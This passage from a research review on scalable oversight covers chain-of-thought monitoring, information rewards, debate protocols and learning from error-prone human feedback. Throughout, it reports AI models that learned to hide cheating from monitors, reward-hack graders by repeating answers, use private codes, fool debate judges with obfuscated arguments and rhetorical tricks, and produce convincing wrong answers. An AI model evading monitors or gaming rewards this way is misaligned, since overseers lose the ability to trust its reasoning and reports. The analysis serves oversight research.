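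Anwar and colleagues then divide the estimate by the length of the output, so that longer outputs get no extra reward. They also cap the reward, so more informative reasoning stops increasing it beyond about 0.03 nats per token.

They tried the reward on the three tasks with loopholes described earlier (Python, hard mathematics and translation into Lean), with another small Qwen model as the monitor. Each task had three training set-ups, which rewarded the model for

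- success at the task alone,
- success at the task and the monitor's approval, or
- success at the task, the monitor's approval and informative reasoning.

For comparison, they also trained the model using the true labels, rewarding it when the monitor's verdict was right and penalising it when the verdict was wrong.

On the Python problems, rewarding the model for the monitor's approval reduced cheating for about 400 steps, but then the model learned to hide its cheating from the monitor and went back to it. On the other two tasks, the monitor's accuracy dropped faster and further with the approval reward than with the task reward alone.

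With the information reward added, the model stopped cheating on the Python problems during training and never started on the mathematics. In both cases, the monitor ended up about as accurate as it was in training with the true labels. On the Lean task, cheating became less common but did not go away, and the monitor's accuracy held up less well. The estimated information was only weakly related to the monitor's accuracy on that task in every set-up, so a reward that raises the information may do little for accuracy.

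The reasoning also became more complete. On the four-point coverage scale, the Lean model scored 0.98 with the task reward, 0.97 with the monitor's approval added and 2.47 with the information reward as well. But coverage can mislead an overseer, because deceptive reasoning can be about as complete as honest reasoning. The mathematics model scored 3.27 when it was learning to fool the monitor and 3.33 with the information reward.

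### Private codes and copied answers

The estimate has a weakness as a measure of oversight because it uses the model's own probabilities. It measures how informative the reasoning is to the model that wrote it, whereas the reader in a prover-verifier game is a weaker model. Reasoning in a private code would earn the full reward, but a human reviewer would learn nothing from it. Anwar and colleagues found that private codes did not generally appear in their experiments, but accept that they could.

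Such codes appeared readily in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026), which trained pairs of models in which a writer described another model's internal state in words and a reader reconstructed the state from the description. The pairs were rewarded only for accurate reconstruction. In a synthetic setting where the true content was known, all five standard training runs produced false statements that the reader relied on anyway. Dingeto then replaced the reader with one trained separately. In the parts of the description that carried these codes, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while the true claims still worked. The writer and its own reader had high mutual information, but the separately trained reader could use little of it.

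A prover-verifier game should be less prone to this. The labels tie the verifier's judgement to whether the answer is right, and if the verifier learned to treat a phrase as a sign of correctness, the sneaky prover could use it too. The contractors also served the same purpose as Dingeto's separately trained reader, since the prover had not been trained on their judgements. The translators in the decoupled game have not yet been tested this way.

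Another worry with the information reward is that the model might copy its answer into its reasoning. A monitor could then use the reasoning to predict every property of the answer, but the reasoning would add no information beyond the answer itself.

Anwar and colleagues looked for copying in a larger open model, GPT-OSS-120B, which they trained for 500 steps on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Some runs used a standard prompt. In others, they used the prompt to tell the model that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable, or to explain the estimator and how to exploit it.

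| Reward | Prompt | Estimated information | Reasoning with two or more copies of the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | Standard | 0.039 | 0.6% | 91.4% |
| Task only | Explains the exploit | 0.041 | 2.0% | 89.8% |
| Information | Standard | 0.051 | 3.8% | 81.6% |
| Information | Says predictability earns reward | 0.064 | 55.1% | 91.3% |
| Information | Explains the exploit | 0.058 | 26.0% | 90.0% |

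They conclude that deliberate gaming is rare, since a judge model found it in about 1% of attempts at most, and that it makes no meaningful difference to the estimated information. The table is less reassuring. With the standard prompt, the information reward raised the estimate by 0.012. Telling the model that predictability earns reward raised it by a further 0.013, and more than half of the chains of thought then repeated the answer. So a model that knows how the reward works can raise the estimate about as much by repeating the answer as the original training did. This case is the more relevant one because models increasingly work out how their graders operate.

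Copying the answer into the reasoning can increase the reward only so much. If the model gives the same answer in all 16 attempts, that answer is about equally likely after every chain of thought, so the estimate is close to zero however often the reasoning repeats it. To get more reward, a model would need to vary its answers between attempts and state each one in its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues looked for artificially varied outputs and found no sign of them.

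### A training run that put pressure on the reasoning

The monitor's approval and the information reward both put pressure on what a model writes, but they had opposite effects. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds another case of harmful pressure. To estimate the effects of training on a model's reasoning, Google analysed a small existing run, not part of any production model, that had put direct pressure on the written reasoning.

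Over the run, words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning from the training signal, the model mentioned cheating at about the same rate throughout. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change, though the comparison rests on two runs.

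If 26% more cheating-like features means 26% more cheating, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. Shortcuts with some mention fell only from 89 to 80, while the vocabulary fell 61%, so the model may have mostly learned to describe them in milder words. A developer who tracked the vocabulary would have seen a large improvement while cheating became more common.

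The pressure in Google's run, like the monitor's approval, seems to have pushed the model to look good. Such pressure depends on what the text says, not on whether it is true. A model that cheats can satisfy it by no longer cheating, which may lower its reward on the task, or by writing innocent reasoning, which does not. As the model learns to write innocent reasoning while cheating, its honest and cheating solutions come with the same reassuring text. This is the case in the example of the 16 attempts where the reasoning carries zero bits about cheating.

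The information reward depends on how closely the text matches the output, so a model that writes the same innocent story before both honest and cheating solutions gets less of it. When Anwar and colleagues combined this reward with the monitor's approval, a model that cheated openly lost the approval, and one that cheated secretly lost some of the information reward. Only an honest model could get both in full. This probably explains why the combination reduced cheating, although the information reward alone doesn't discourage it.

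Developers have also accidentally put pressure on the reasoning of released models. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time.

### The case for leaving reasoning untrained

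OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that the company's models often stated their intentions openly, in phrases such as "Let's hack". Penalising such thoughts did not stop most of the misbehaviour and led the models to hide their intent. OpenAI therefore advised developers not to apply strong training pressure to a model's reasoning. Google similarly avoids training against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal, according to the report quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*.

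Part of the argument is that reasoning has been good evidence because models have had little practice at shaping it. Training on the reasoning gives a model that practice. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* covers an OpenAI study in which 13 models altered their reasoning as instructed between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. GPT-6 Astra scored 61% on a similar measure, which suggests that this protection is already weakening.

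The damage is also hard to detect from the training run itself, because training has changed the signal that would reveal it, as with the cheating vocabulary in Google's run. If developers don't train on the reasoning, they keep a source of evidence that no reward has taught the model to manage, and can use it to check whether training on the outputs has gone wrong.

But untrained reasoning doesn't always reveal what a model is doing. Anwar and colleagues found that reasoning didn't match behaviour on two tasks, even with no pressure on the reasoning. In AISI's tests for cheating, every model tried to cheat, and models often didn't reason about it in their chain of thought. Seeing the reasoning can even make a monitor worse. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a simulated security test by AISI in which GPT-6.2 Astra monitored GPT-6 Astra. The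 monitor missed 19% of the logs that contained a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. An ideal reader would do no worse with more information, so the monitor must have misused the extra text, perhaps because it accepted the other model's justifications. The source doesn't give the number of logs or a cause, and two models from the same family may share blind spots.

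The experiments with the information reward are promising, but they used mostly small models and loopholes that the researchers had planted and could measure. A developer who applied the reward to a leading model would give up untouched reasoning for reasoning that is more informative by the model's own estimate. If the model found a way to score well on that estimate and still mislead people, the developer might not notice.

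Separating the solver from the translator, as Kim and Lee do, could give some of the benefit without this risk. A developer could train the translator's text for human readers and leave the solver's reasoning for monitors. In 2025, OpenAI similarly suggested using a separate model to summarise or clean up reasoning before users see it. The translator would still be under pressure to look good because its reward depends on convincing a verifier. Reviewers could use its text to check whether an answer is right, but they would need the solver's reasoning to look for signs of cheating.

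## Can two opposing models reduce what a human must check?

Kim and Lee's translator argues for an answer without an opponent. In debate, two models defend opposite answers, and a judge, who may know much less than either of them, decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped each model would expose the weak points in the other's case, so the judge could settle a hard question by examining a small part of it. If lies are harder to defend than to refute, a developer could train models to be honest by rewarding the winner.

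### Checking one step out of a million

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little the judge needs to read. They consider a circuit, a computation built from gates that each take two bits and output one. An AND gate, for instance, outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. Everyone knows which gates the circuit contains and how they connect, and the models disagree about whether its final output is 0 or 1. The debate, called cross-examination, has three steps:

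1. The proponent, which claims that the output is 0, writes down the output of every gate.
2. The challenger names one gate whose stated output doesn't follow from its inputs. It can also point out that the final gate, as written, outputs 1.
3. The judge looks up that gate's stated output and its two inputs, and checks whether they fit. If they don't, the challenger wins.

Suppose the circuit computes (a AND b) OR (c AND d), where c is 0 and the rest are 1. The true output is 1. A proponent that claims 0 could write that the first AND gate outputs 0, even though both of its inputs are 1. Or it could write that gate correctly and claim that 1 OR 0 is 0. In either case, one gate's value visibly contradicts its inputs. A wrong output requires such an error in a circuit of any size, because if every gate followed from its inputs, the final output would be right. A proponent with the right answer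 can write every gate correctly, so the challenger has no error to point to.

In a circuit of 2²⁰ gates, about a million, it takes 20 bits to name one gate. The gate's stated output and two inputs add 3 bits, so the judge reads at most 23 bits. For a circuit of s gates, the limit is log₂ s + 3 bits. A reviewer searching alone for one wrong gate would start with 20 bits of uncertainty about its location, which the challenger removes by naming the gate. The judge doesn't need to trust the challenger, because checking the gate exposes a false accusation.

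The result extends far beyond circuits of this size. Irving, Christiano and Amodei had shown that debate between models with unlimited computing power can settle any problem a computer could solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, however long the computation took. The proponent states what the computer's memory would contain halfway through, the challenger picks the half it claims contains the error, and they repeat the process on that half. In 100 rounds, this narrows a run of 2¹⁰⁰ steps to a single step.

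The judge's work in such a debate is also a computation, so the proponent can write that out too, and the challenger can name one wrong step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to log n can decide anything that efficient debate can decide.

They also prove that the judge can't generally read much less. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each one based on the ones before, has fewer than 2^ℓ positions it could read. If the answer depends on every one of n input bits, the judge must be able to read any of them, so ℓ must be at least log₂ n. For a million input bits, that is 20. Letting the judge choose positions at random and be wrong up to a third of the time saves at most about three bits.

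According to the paper's conclusion, a problem with a million-bit input requires reading only around 20 bits, however complex the problem is. The theorems prove less than this, because the number of bits also depends on the size of the computation. If the computation takes 2⁴⁰ gates, the proven upper limit is 43 bits. That is still very little to read, but the proponent would have to write out about a trillion gate values.

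### What the theorem assumes

Few questions in oversight are already written as circuits. A debater could break the question of whether a `git push` is dangerous into smaller ones that a judge could look up, such as where "origin" points, whether that repository is public and whether the files contain a password. But the answer also depends on whether the team would mind publishing the code, and there are no agreed steps for checking that. Even where such steps exist, there may be too many. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a model can reach an answer by a short computation whose human-checkable version is too long for the model to write out.

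The theorem also assumes that the judge checks the disputed gate correctly. If a judge misjudges 10% of gates at random, the verdict is wrong in 10% of disputed cases, because it depends on a single check. By MacKay's formula, the verdict carries at most 0.53 bits about who is right, although the judge has read 23 bits. Taking the majority of three independent checks of the same gate would reduce the error rate to 2.8%.

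Repeating the check doesn't help when the judge always misjudges the same kind of step, and debate makes such systematic errors worse. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects a tenth of all correct steps, always the same ones. Given a million correct steps, a dishonest challenger can then successfully dispute any of about 100,000. If it knows the judge's habits, it can win nearly every debate, so a 10% error rate per step becomes nearly 100% per verdict. Similarly, a dishonest proponent can make its one false step a kind that the judge reliably accepts.

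*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes recent work by Voudouris and colleagues, who call this judge hacking and argue that a jury of judges with different weaknesses might limit it. Mahran's argument about blind spots implies that such a jury helps only if at least one judge can tell the disputed step from a correct one.

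The third assumption is that the challenger can find the wrong step. The debaters in the theorem have unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how much the judge must read when that power is limited. A challenger that knew the answer was wrong but had to guess which gate was wrong would be right about once in a million debates. If true and false claims were equally common, each verdict would carry about half a millionth of a bit about whether the claim was true, even if the judge never made a mistake checking a gate.

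### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

This problem appeared in early experiments in which people played both the debaters and the judges. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate, which they called an obfuscated argument.

A slightly tightened version of their illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime. Any number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so the debater divides the range up to the square root into a million intervals and claims that each one contains no prime factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. The honest debater can run a standard test to show that the number is not prime, and so knows that one of the claims is false,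 but can't identify it without knowing roughly where the factor lies, which nobody does.

The honest debater's argument is a long proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater can reply that some step must be wrong but that it can't tell which. The judge therefore faces two long arguments, and each debater claims the other's contains an error. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, and so is almost every step in the dishonest one.

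Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would defeat a real judge, who could learn that factoring a number is much harder than testing whether it is prime. But they were able to build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and saw no feature that reliably distinguished them from honest ones. In such an argument, the debater repeatedly supports its answer with a claim that sounds natural and that, if the answer is wrong, has about an even chance of being true. After many such steps, even the debater doesn't know where the errors are.

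Honest arguments also demanded a lot from the judge. Two that were less than half worked out already had around 30 entries each in their trees of claims. To side with the honest debater on a single claim, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. They concluded that an argument deserves trust only if it is small enough for someone to find a flaw in it, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make its conclusion wrong.

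### Debate over robust arguments

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the second model's job. The prover breaks its claim into sub-claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability of being true instead of looking for a flaw. The prover then picks one sub-claim and marks its probability as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. A prover that has built an obfuscated argument can't locate its errors, so it can't identify which estimates are wrong, and hiding the flaw from the estimator no longer wins the debate.

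This works only for arguments whose conclusions don't change when the estimates are slightly off. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the debate can still go wrong on a particular one. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes the second limitation with a simpler protocol.

How easily a challenger can expose a false conclusion depends on how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the judgements beneath it. Suppose a statistical assumption counts as justified if most of 99 published papers are sound and support it, and the proponent claims that 66 do. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 papers really support the assumption, so at least 17 of the 66 claims are false. A challenger that doesn't know which papers are bad can pick one of the 66 at random, and its chance of finding a false claim is at least 17 in 66, or about 26%. If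 the proponent claims only 50 supporting papers, a single false claim is enough to overturn the conclusion, and a random pick may find it only 2% of the time.

| What the proponent says | False claims needed to overturn it | Chance that one random pick finds a false claim | Sensitivity ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support it | 17 | at least 26% | 3.9 |
| 50 of 99 papers support it | 1 | at least 2% | 50 |
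| All 99 steps of a proof hold | 1 | at least 1% | 99 |

For other ways of combining sub-claims, the challenger gives each sub-claim a weight. Any set of sub-claims that would overturn the conclusion if they were all wrong must have a total weight of at least 1, and the challenger minimizes the sum of all the weights. That smallest sum is the sensitivity, ρ. The challenger then picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. If the conclusion is false, the proponent's false answers form such a set, so the challenger picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

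In the full protocol, the proponent breaks down the chosen sub-claim in the same way, and this repeats for d levels until a human judges one simple statement. If the sensitivity at any level exceeds an agreed limit, the proponent loses at once. Otherwise, a single run exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

If each claim splits into 99 sub-claims at each of three levels, the tree has 970,299 simple statements at the bottom. The human judges one of them per run. If ρ is at most 4, one run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim, and 147 runs have at least a 90% chance. An earlier protocol needs only one human judgement, but Li, Xun and colleagues point out that its debaters may have to work through the whole tree.

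They also prove that no protocol can do much better if human judgement is a black box, which the debaters and judge can consult only by asking questions. When every level has a sensitivity of at least 4, any protocol needs at least 52 judgements to be right 90% of the time, whichever answer is true. Their protocol is called instance-optimal because this limit applies to each particular problem, not only to the hardest ones.

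The proof assumes that the human's answers are correct, and the repeated runs make mistakes more harmful. If the judge wrongly rejects 10% of true statements, an honest proponent will face about 15 rejections in 147 runs, and one rejection is enough to lose. Taking the majority view of 13 independent judges on each statement would reduce the chance of wrongly rejecting an honest proponent to about 1.5%. That takes 1,911 judgements, still far fewer than 970,299.

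The protocol's larger drawback is that it rules out some arguments. The claim "This program never leaks the password" is false if any one of the program's functions leaks it, so the claim resembles the 99-step proof in the table. Many safety claims have this form. The challenger would win a debate over such a claim by showing that the argument is too sensitive, even if the program were safe. Cross-examination can handle a fragile claim, but only if the challenger can find the flaw.

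### Experiments with human judges

No experiment has tested people on the 23-bit version of debate. In the experiments so far, the judge reads a whole transcript and chooses a side.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had pairs of models debate questions about science-fiction stories that the models could read and the judges couldn't. Software marked quotations that matched the text as verified, and the judges were told to trust only those. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

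Human judges chose the right answer out of two 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. If the judges erred equally often in both directions, each verdict supplied about 0.47, 0.24 and 0.03 bits respectively. The debate transcripts had at most 900 words, while a typical story had about 7,000 tokens. In earlier research, people who read the full stories answered the hard questions correctly 89% of the time, though Khan and colleagues expected full readers to do better on the filtered set of questions used in their study. Debate thus let judges read much less with little loss of accuracy.

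AI judges became more accurate when the debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate when the consultants did. The human judges' mistakes in debate came mostly from weak arguments by the honest side, such as badly chosen quotations.

The judges in that study lacked the information the debaters had. Two later studies tested people who could already have an opinion. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views of COVID-19 assessed factual claims about it. Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on little-known topics in science and technology, such as whether supersonic airliners ever had an established market. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with three turns of up to 100 words each. Participants in both studies gave a verdict before and after the debate.

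| Study | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues (separate unaided judges) | 60% | 88% | 60% | 78% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The 16-point gain in the last row looks large partly because the debate group started below chance. The percentages imply that 53 of 92 people were right after the debate, and random guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Two more groups read debates and gave verdicts before discussing them with others. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, so debate probably helped by about ten points. Debate's lead over consultancy after the intervention is also about ten points, but this is only about 1.5 standard errors because the consultancy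 group had 80 people. Carro and colleagues wrote the claims themselves, and no outside experts checked which were true.

Judges who were more confident after a debate were more often right. Among those who reported at least 75% confidence, 74% were right, compared with 61% overall.

Debaters can also exploit a human judge's biases. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, used four detective stories with known culprits. One model accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most debates, the researchers had one side use a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a side.

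The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (uncertainty interval 2.9 to 14.2). They worked for either side, so they made the verdict depend less on the truth. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges, so an average trick might have less effect. Only 30% of participants identified which side was using a trick. Those who did chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others.

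Participants were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. The average is 52%, barely better than guessing. It is unclear how much of the difference came from speaking order, because the truthful side spoke first in the same two stories throughout, and those stories may have been easier.

The gap between 52% and the 88% in the story-reading experiment is probably due in large part to what the judges could check. Software verified the quotations in that experiment, while readers of the detective debates had to weigh competing interpretations of the same facts. Khan and colleagues warned that without verified evidence, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which its answer was right. In the detective study, participants who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the other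 participants who gave explanations. Those who cited physical evidence may have been better at the task, so directing everyone to that evidence might not produce the same result.

Results for AI judges are mixed. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after it read the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Both models probably already knew many of the answers.

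*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested AI judges on code and logic problems with checkable answers, comparing debate with consultancy in five pairings of models. Debate helped in three pairings, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In the other two, debate made no difference, and the judges did much less checking of their own once a critic joined. Removing the later rounds of rebuttal had no measurable effect on the judges, and a single critique gave most of the benefit at a lower cost.

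## What does a model learn from an overseer who errs?

A mistaken verdict in a debate misleads whoever relies on that answer. When developers train a model on verdicts, a mistake also affects how the model answers later questions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, people compare or rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they favour. The damage depends less on how often the overseer errs than on whether the errors follow a pattern.

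### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a coding model can write a sound or a flawed version of each kind of program. A reviewer compares the two versions a number of times, and the model learns whichever wins more often. The table gives the chance that the model learns the flawed version of a given kind of program.

| Reviewer's errors | 1 comparison | 11 comparisons | 101 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
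| Picks the flawed version 30% of the time, at random | 30% | 8% | 0.001% |
| Always picks the flawed version for 30% of kinds, never for the rest | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Picks the flawed version 60% of the time, at random | 60% | 75% | 98% |

How well a model learns from a reviewer with a 30% error rate depends on whether the errors are random. Random errors cancel out over many comparisons as long as the reviewer is right more often than not. Errors that recur on the same kinds of program don't cancel out, and if the reviewer prefers the flawed version of those programs even slightly more often than not, extra comparisons make the model more likely to learn the flaw.

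UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, part of the institute's research agenda, lists sources of systematic error in training signals, including limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning, moral blind spots and idiosyncratic prior beliefs. Some of these vary from person to person. If 11 reviewers each have blind spots covering 30% of the kinds of output they judge, and these overlap only by chance, a model trained on their majority vote learns the flawed version for about 8% of kinds. This is the same rate as if the errors were random. Pooling their judgments does not correct a blind spot that all the reviewers share.

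Another question in the agenda is whether training should give confident judgements more weight. If errors are independent, the best weight for a judgement with probability p of being right is ln(p/(1 − p)), so one that is 90% reliable counts about five times as much as one that is 60% reliable. This works only if confidence tracks accuracy. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* were often highly confident in their judgements when they had missed defects, and weighting by confidence would give those errors more influence.

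### How training finds the overseer's mistakes

The reviewer in the table compares versions that someone else chose. During training, though, the model's answers change in response to the verdicts, so a rare systematic error can become common.

Suppose 70% of a model's answers are sound, 29% are obviously wrong and 1% are wrong but convincing. The overseer approves 90% of the sound answers, 10% of the obviously wrong ones and all the convincing wrong ones. In each round, the developer keeps the approved answers and trains the model to produce the three types in the same proportions as in the approved set.

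| Round | Sound answers | Convincing wrong answers | Answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 1% | 67% |
| 3 | 98% | 2% | 90% |
| 40 | 51% | 49% | 95% |
| 80 | 2% | 98% | 99.8% |

Before training, the overseer misjudges about 11% of answers. Convincing wrong answers account for only one of those 11 percentage points, but their ratio to sound answers grows by a ninth each round. The other errors barely matter, because obviously wrong answers nearly vanish within three rounds of training. The approval rate rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that rate would think the model was steadily improving.

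If the overseer approved 80% of the convincing wrong answers, they would still slowly disappear. Training can remove wrong answers even when the overseer catches few of them, as long as the overseer approves them less often than right answers. In practice, developers usually stop training much earlier, and a model can also discover convincing errors that it never made at the start.

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) collect cases in which feedback rewarded the wrong behaviour because the evaluator misunderstood what had happened. In a 2017 example, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but they approved because it looked like a grasp. In a later experiment, a simulated overseer couldn't see whether an agent had reached a good goal (a diamond)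 or a bad one (a ghost), and the agent learned to approach the ghost.

Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that language models trained on human feedback could mislead people. Their evaluators had limited time or skill to check answers to questions and programming tasks, and overestimated how well the models performed. Kirchner's sneaky prover also learned to write convincing errors, but it was instructed to. Ordinary feedback can produce them without that instruction, since an evaluator who can't tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one rewards both.

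### The limit on what feedback can convey

A model can also learn the wrong thing because the feedback contains too little information. Cao uses Fano's inequality to derive a minimum error from the capacity of the two human channels, from wishes to judgement and from judgement to feedback.

Suppose there are M equally likely things that people might want, which Cao calls targets, and the model must pick an action suited to the right one. A suitable action costs at most ε, and any other costs at least ε + Δ. If the feedback carries at most C bits about the target, then

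average loss ≥ (ε + Δ) × (1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M)

If the loss is 0 for the right choice and 1 for a wrong one, then ε is 0, Δ is 1, and the average loss is the error rate. With one bit of feedback and 16 targets, the error rate is at least 50%, as with the flaw hidden in one of 16 files. With 1,024 targets, it is at least 1 − 2/10, or 80%. If the bit is a single yes/no answer, the error rate with 1,024 targets is at least 99.8%.

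The formula also gives the feedback needed for a desired accuracy. To reduce the error rate to 10% with 1,024 targets, the feedback must carry at least 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 bits.

The limit is much weaker when small mistakes cause little loss. Suppose a model must put five answers in the right order, and its loss is the share of the ten pairs it orders wrongly. There are 120 possible orders, but the smallest mistake gives a loss of only 0.1, so with one bit of feedback the lower limit on average loss is only about 0.07.

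#### Can more labels overcome it?

Cao concludes that more labels alone cannot lower the minimum, because the number of labels doesn't appear in the formula. It is absent because the learner in the theorem chooses its action after one piece of feedback about the target. Elsewhere in the analysis, Cao assumes a fresh target for every label, so a thousand labels may carry a thousand times as much information, but about a thousand different targets.

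The result changes if the learner gets several independent pieces of feedback about the same target. Then m labels can carry up to m × C bits, and the minimum error rate becomes

1 − (m × C + 1) / log₂ M

With 16 targets and one-bit labels, the formula reaches zero at three labels, so it no longer rules out success. But a learner needs four yes/no answers to identify the target.

Suppose the 16 targets are numbered in binary with four digits, and a reviewer answers yes/no questions about one digit at a time, with an independent 10% chance of error on each answer. A single answer carries 0.53 bits, so Cao's formula gives an error rate of at least 62%. A learner that asks about each digit once is wrong 34% of the time. If it asks about each digit five times and takes the majority answer, it is wrong about 3% of the time. These 20 labels bring the error rate far below 62%, which was supposed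 to be the minimum for any number of labels.

Extra labels don't help if they all answer the same question. Twenty answers about the first digit carry at most one bit, so the learner is still wrong at least 14 times in 16. Extra labels also don't help if the reviewer makes one mistaken judgement and repeats it, because by the data-processing inequality the labels can't carry more information about the target than the judgement does. If two of the 16 targets look identical to the reviewer, the learner has to guess between them, and its error rate can't fall below 1 in 16 however many labels it gets.

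Cao's conclusion is therefore right about systematic errors in judgement, but too pessimistic about random errors and about cases where different labels reflect the same underlying preference. For example, a thousand comparisons of different programs might all provide evidence about how much people dislike security flaws.

#### Learning the labellers' habits

Cao also divides the information a trained model has absorbed from its data into two parts. One is about what people want, and the feedback's capacity limits its size. The other is about the particular labels, including their noise and biases. Once the model has learned what the labels reveal about people's wishes, it can improve its fit only by learning more about the labels themselves. Cao suggests this may help explain sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and reward hacking (earning reward without doing the task).

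The division is mathematically sound, but it doesn't show how harmful the second part is. A model that memorises a few random labelling mistakes gains nothing useful, but one that learns that labellers prefer long answers can exploit that preference on every question. Both the mistakes and the preference count as information about the labels, and Cao ran no experiment to separate them.

### How many bits does a comparison carry?

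In RLHF, people often just choose the better of two answers. Nixon (2026), in *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication*, notes that such a choice conveys at most one bit, and estimates one to two bits for a comparison that also records how strong the preference is. A five-point scale could carry up to log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, but human inconsistency reduces this. Nixon calls the one-to-two-bit estimate a modelling assumption, not a measurement.

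One bit per comparison is an optimistic estimate. If both answers are equally likely to be better and the reviewer picks the wrong one 30% of the time, a comparison carries 0.12 bits. Getting the 8 bits from the earlier example would then take at least 68 comparisons. A predictable choice also carries less information. If one of two models writes the better answer 90% of the time, even a perfect reviewer's choice between their answers carries only 0.47 bits.

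Richer feedback can carry much more:

| Feedback | Most it can carry |
|---|---|
| Choice between two answers | 1 bit |
| Choice between two answers, with "about equal" allowed | 1.6 bits |
| Rating on a five-point scale | 2.3 bits |
| Full ranking of four answers | 4.6 bits |
| The faulty line in a 64-line program | 6 bits |

A ranking of four answers settles six pairwise comparisons but carries fewer than six bits, because some comparisons follow from others. For example, if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.

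These gains come in the second of Cao's two channels, from judgement to feedback. They help a reviewer who has noticed that a program leaks passwords but could otherwise only click "worse". A reviewer who missed the leak can't report it in any format, and a paragraph praising the program teaches the model the same error in more detail. But written comments can also reveal what the reviewer thought the program did, which a developer can compare with what it does.

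### When one wrong verdict causes many mistakes

In the examples so far, feedback relates directly to the answer. Feedback from debate is less direct, because the judge rules on whether the arguments establish an answer, and nobody reveals which answer was right. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can make wrong verdicts much more harmful to learning.

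Lechner and colleagues treat training as a series of rounds, each a debate over an answer that one debater proposes. The debaters don't know in advance which arguments the judge will find decisive. They cooperate to learn the right answers as fast as possible, and Lechner and colleagues count the wrong answers proposed along the way. For a given problem, d is the number of mistakes that the best fixed strategy can be forced to make when every verdict is correct.

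They prove that for any d there is a problem on which k wrong verdicts force every learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. In their example, the same yes/no question is asked in every round, and each debate has room for two of 4d possible arguments. If the right answer is "no", the judge always rules "no". If it is "yes", exactly one argument is decisive, and the judge rules "yes" whenever a debater uses it.

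With a reliable judge, the debaters can try every argument in 2d rounds. If they alternately propose "yes" and "no" while they search, they are wrong in d of them, and afterwards they know the answer. If the judge instead wrongly rules "no" the first k times that the decisive argument appears, the debaters can't dismiss an argument until it has failed k + 1 times. The search then takes k + 1 times as long and produces up to d × (k + 1) mistakes. For d = 10 and k = 10, the maximum is 110 mistakes instead of 10.

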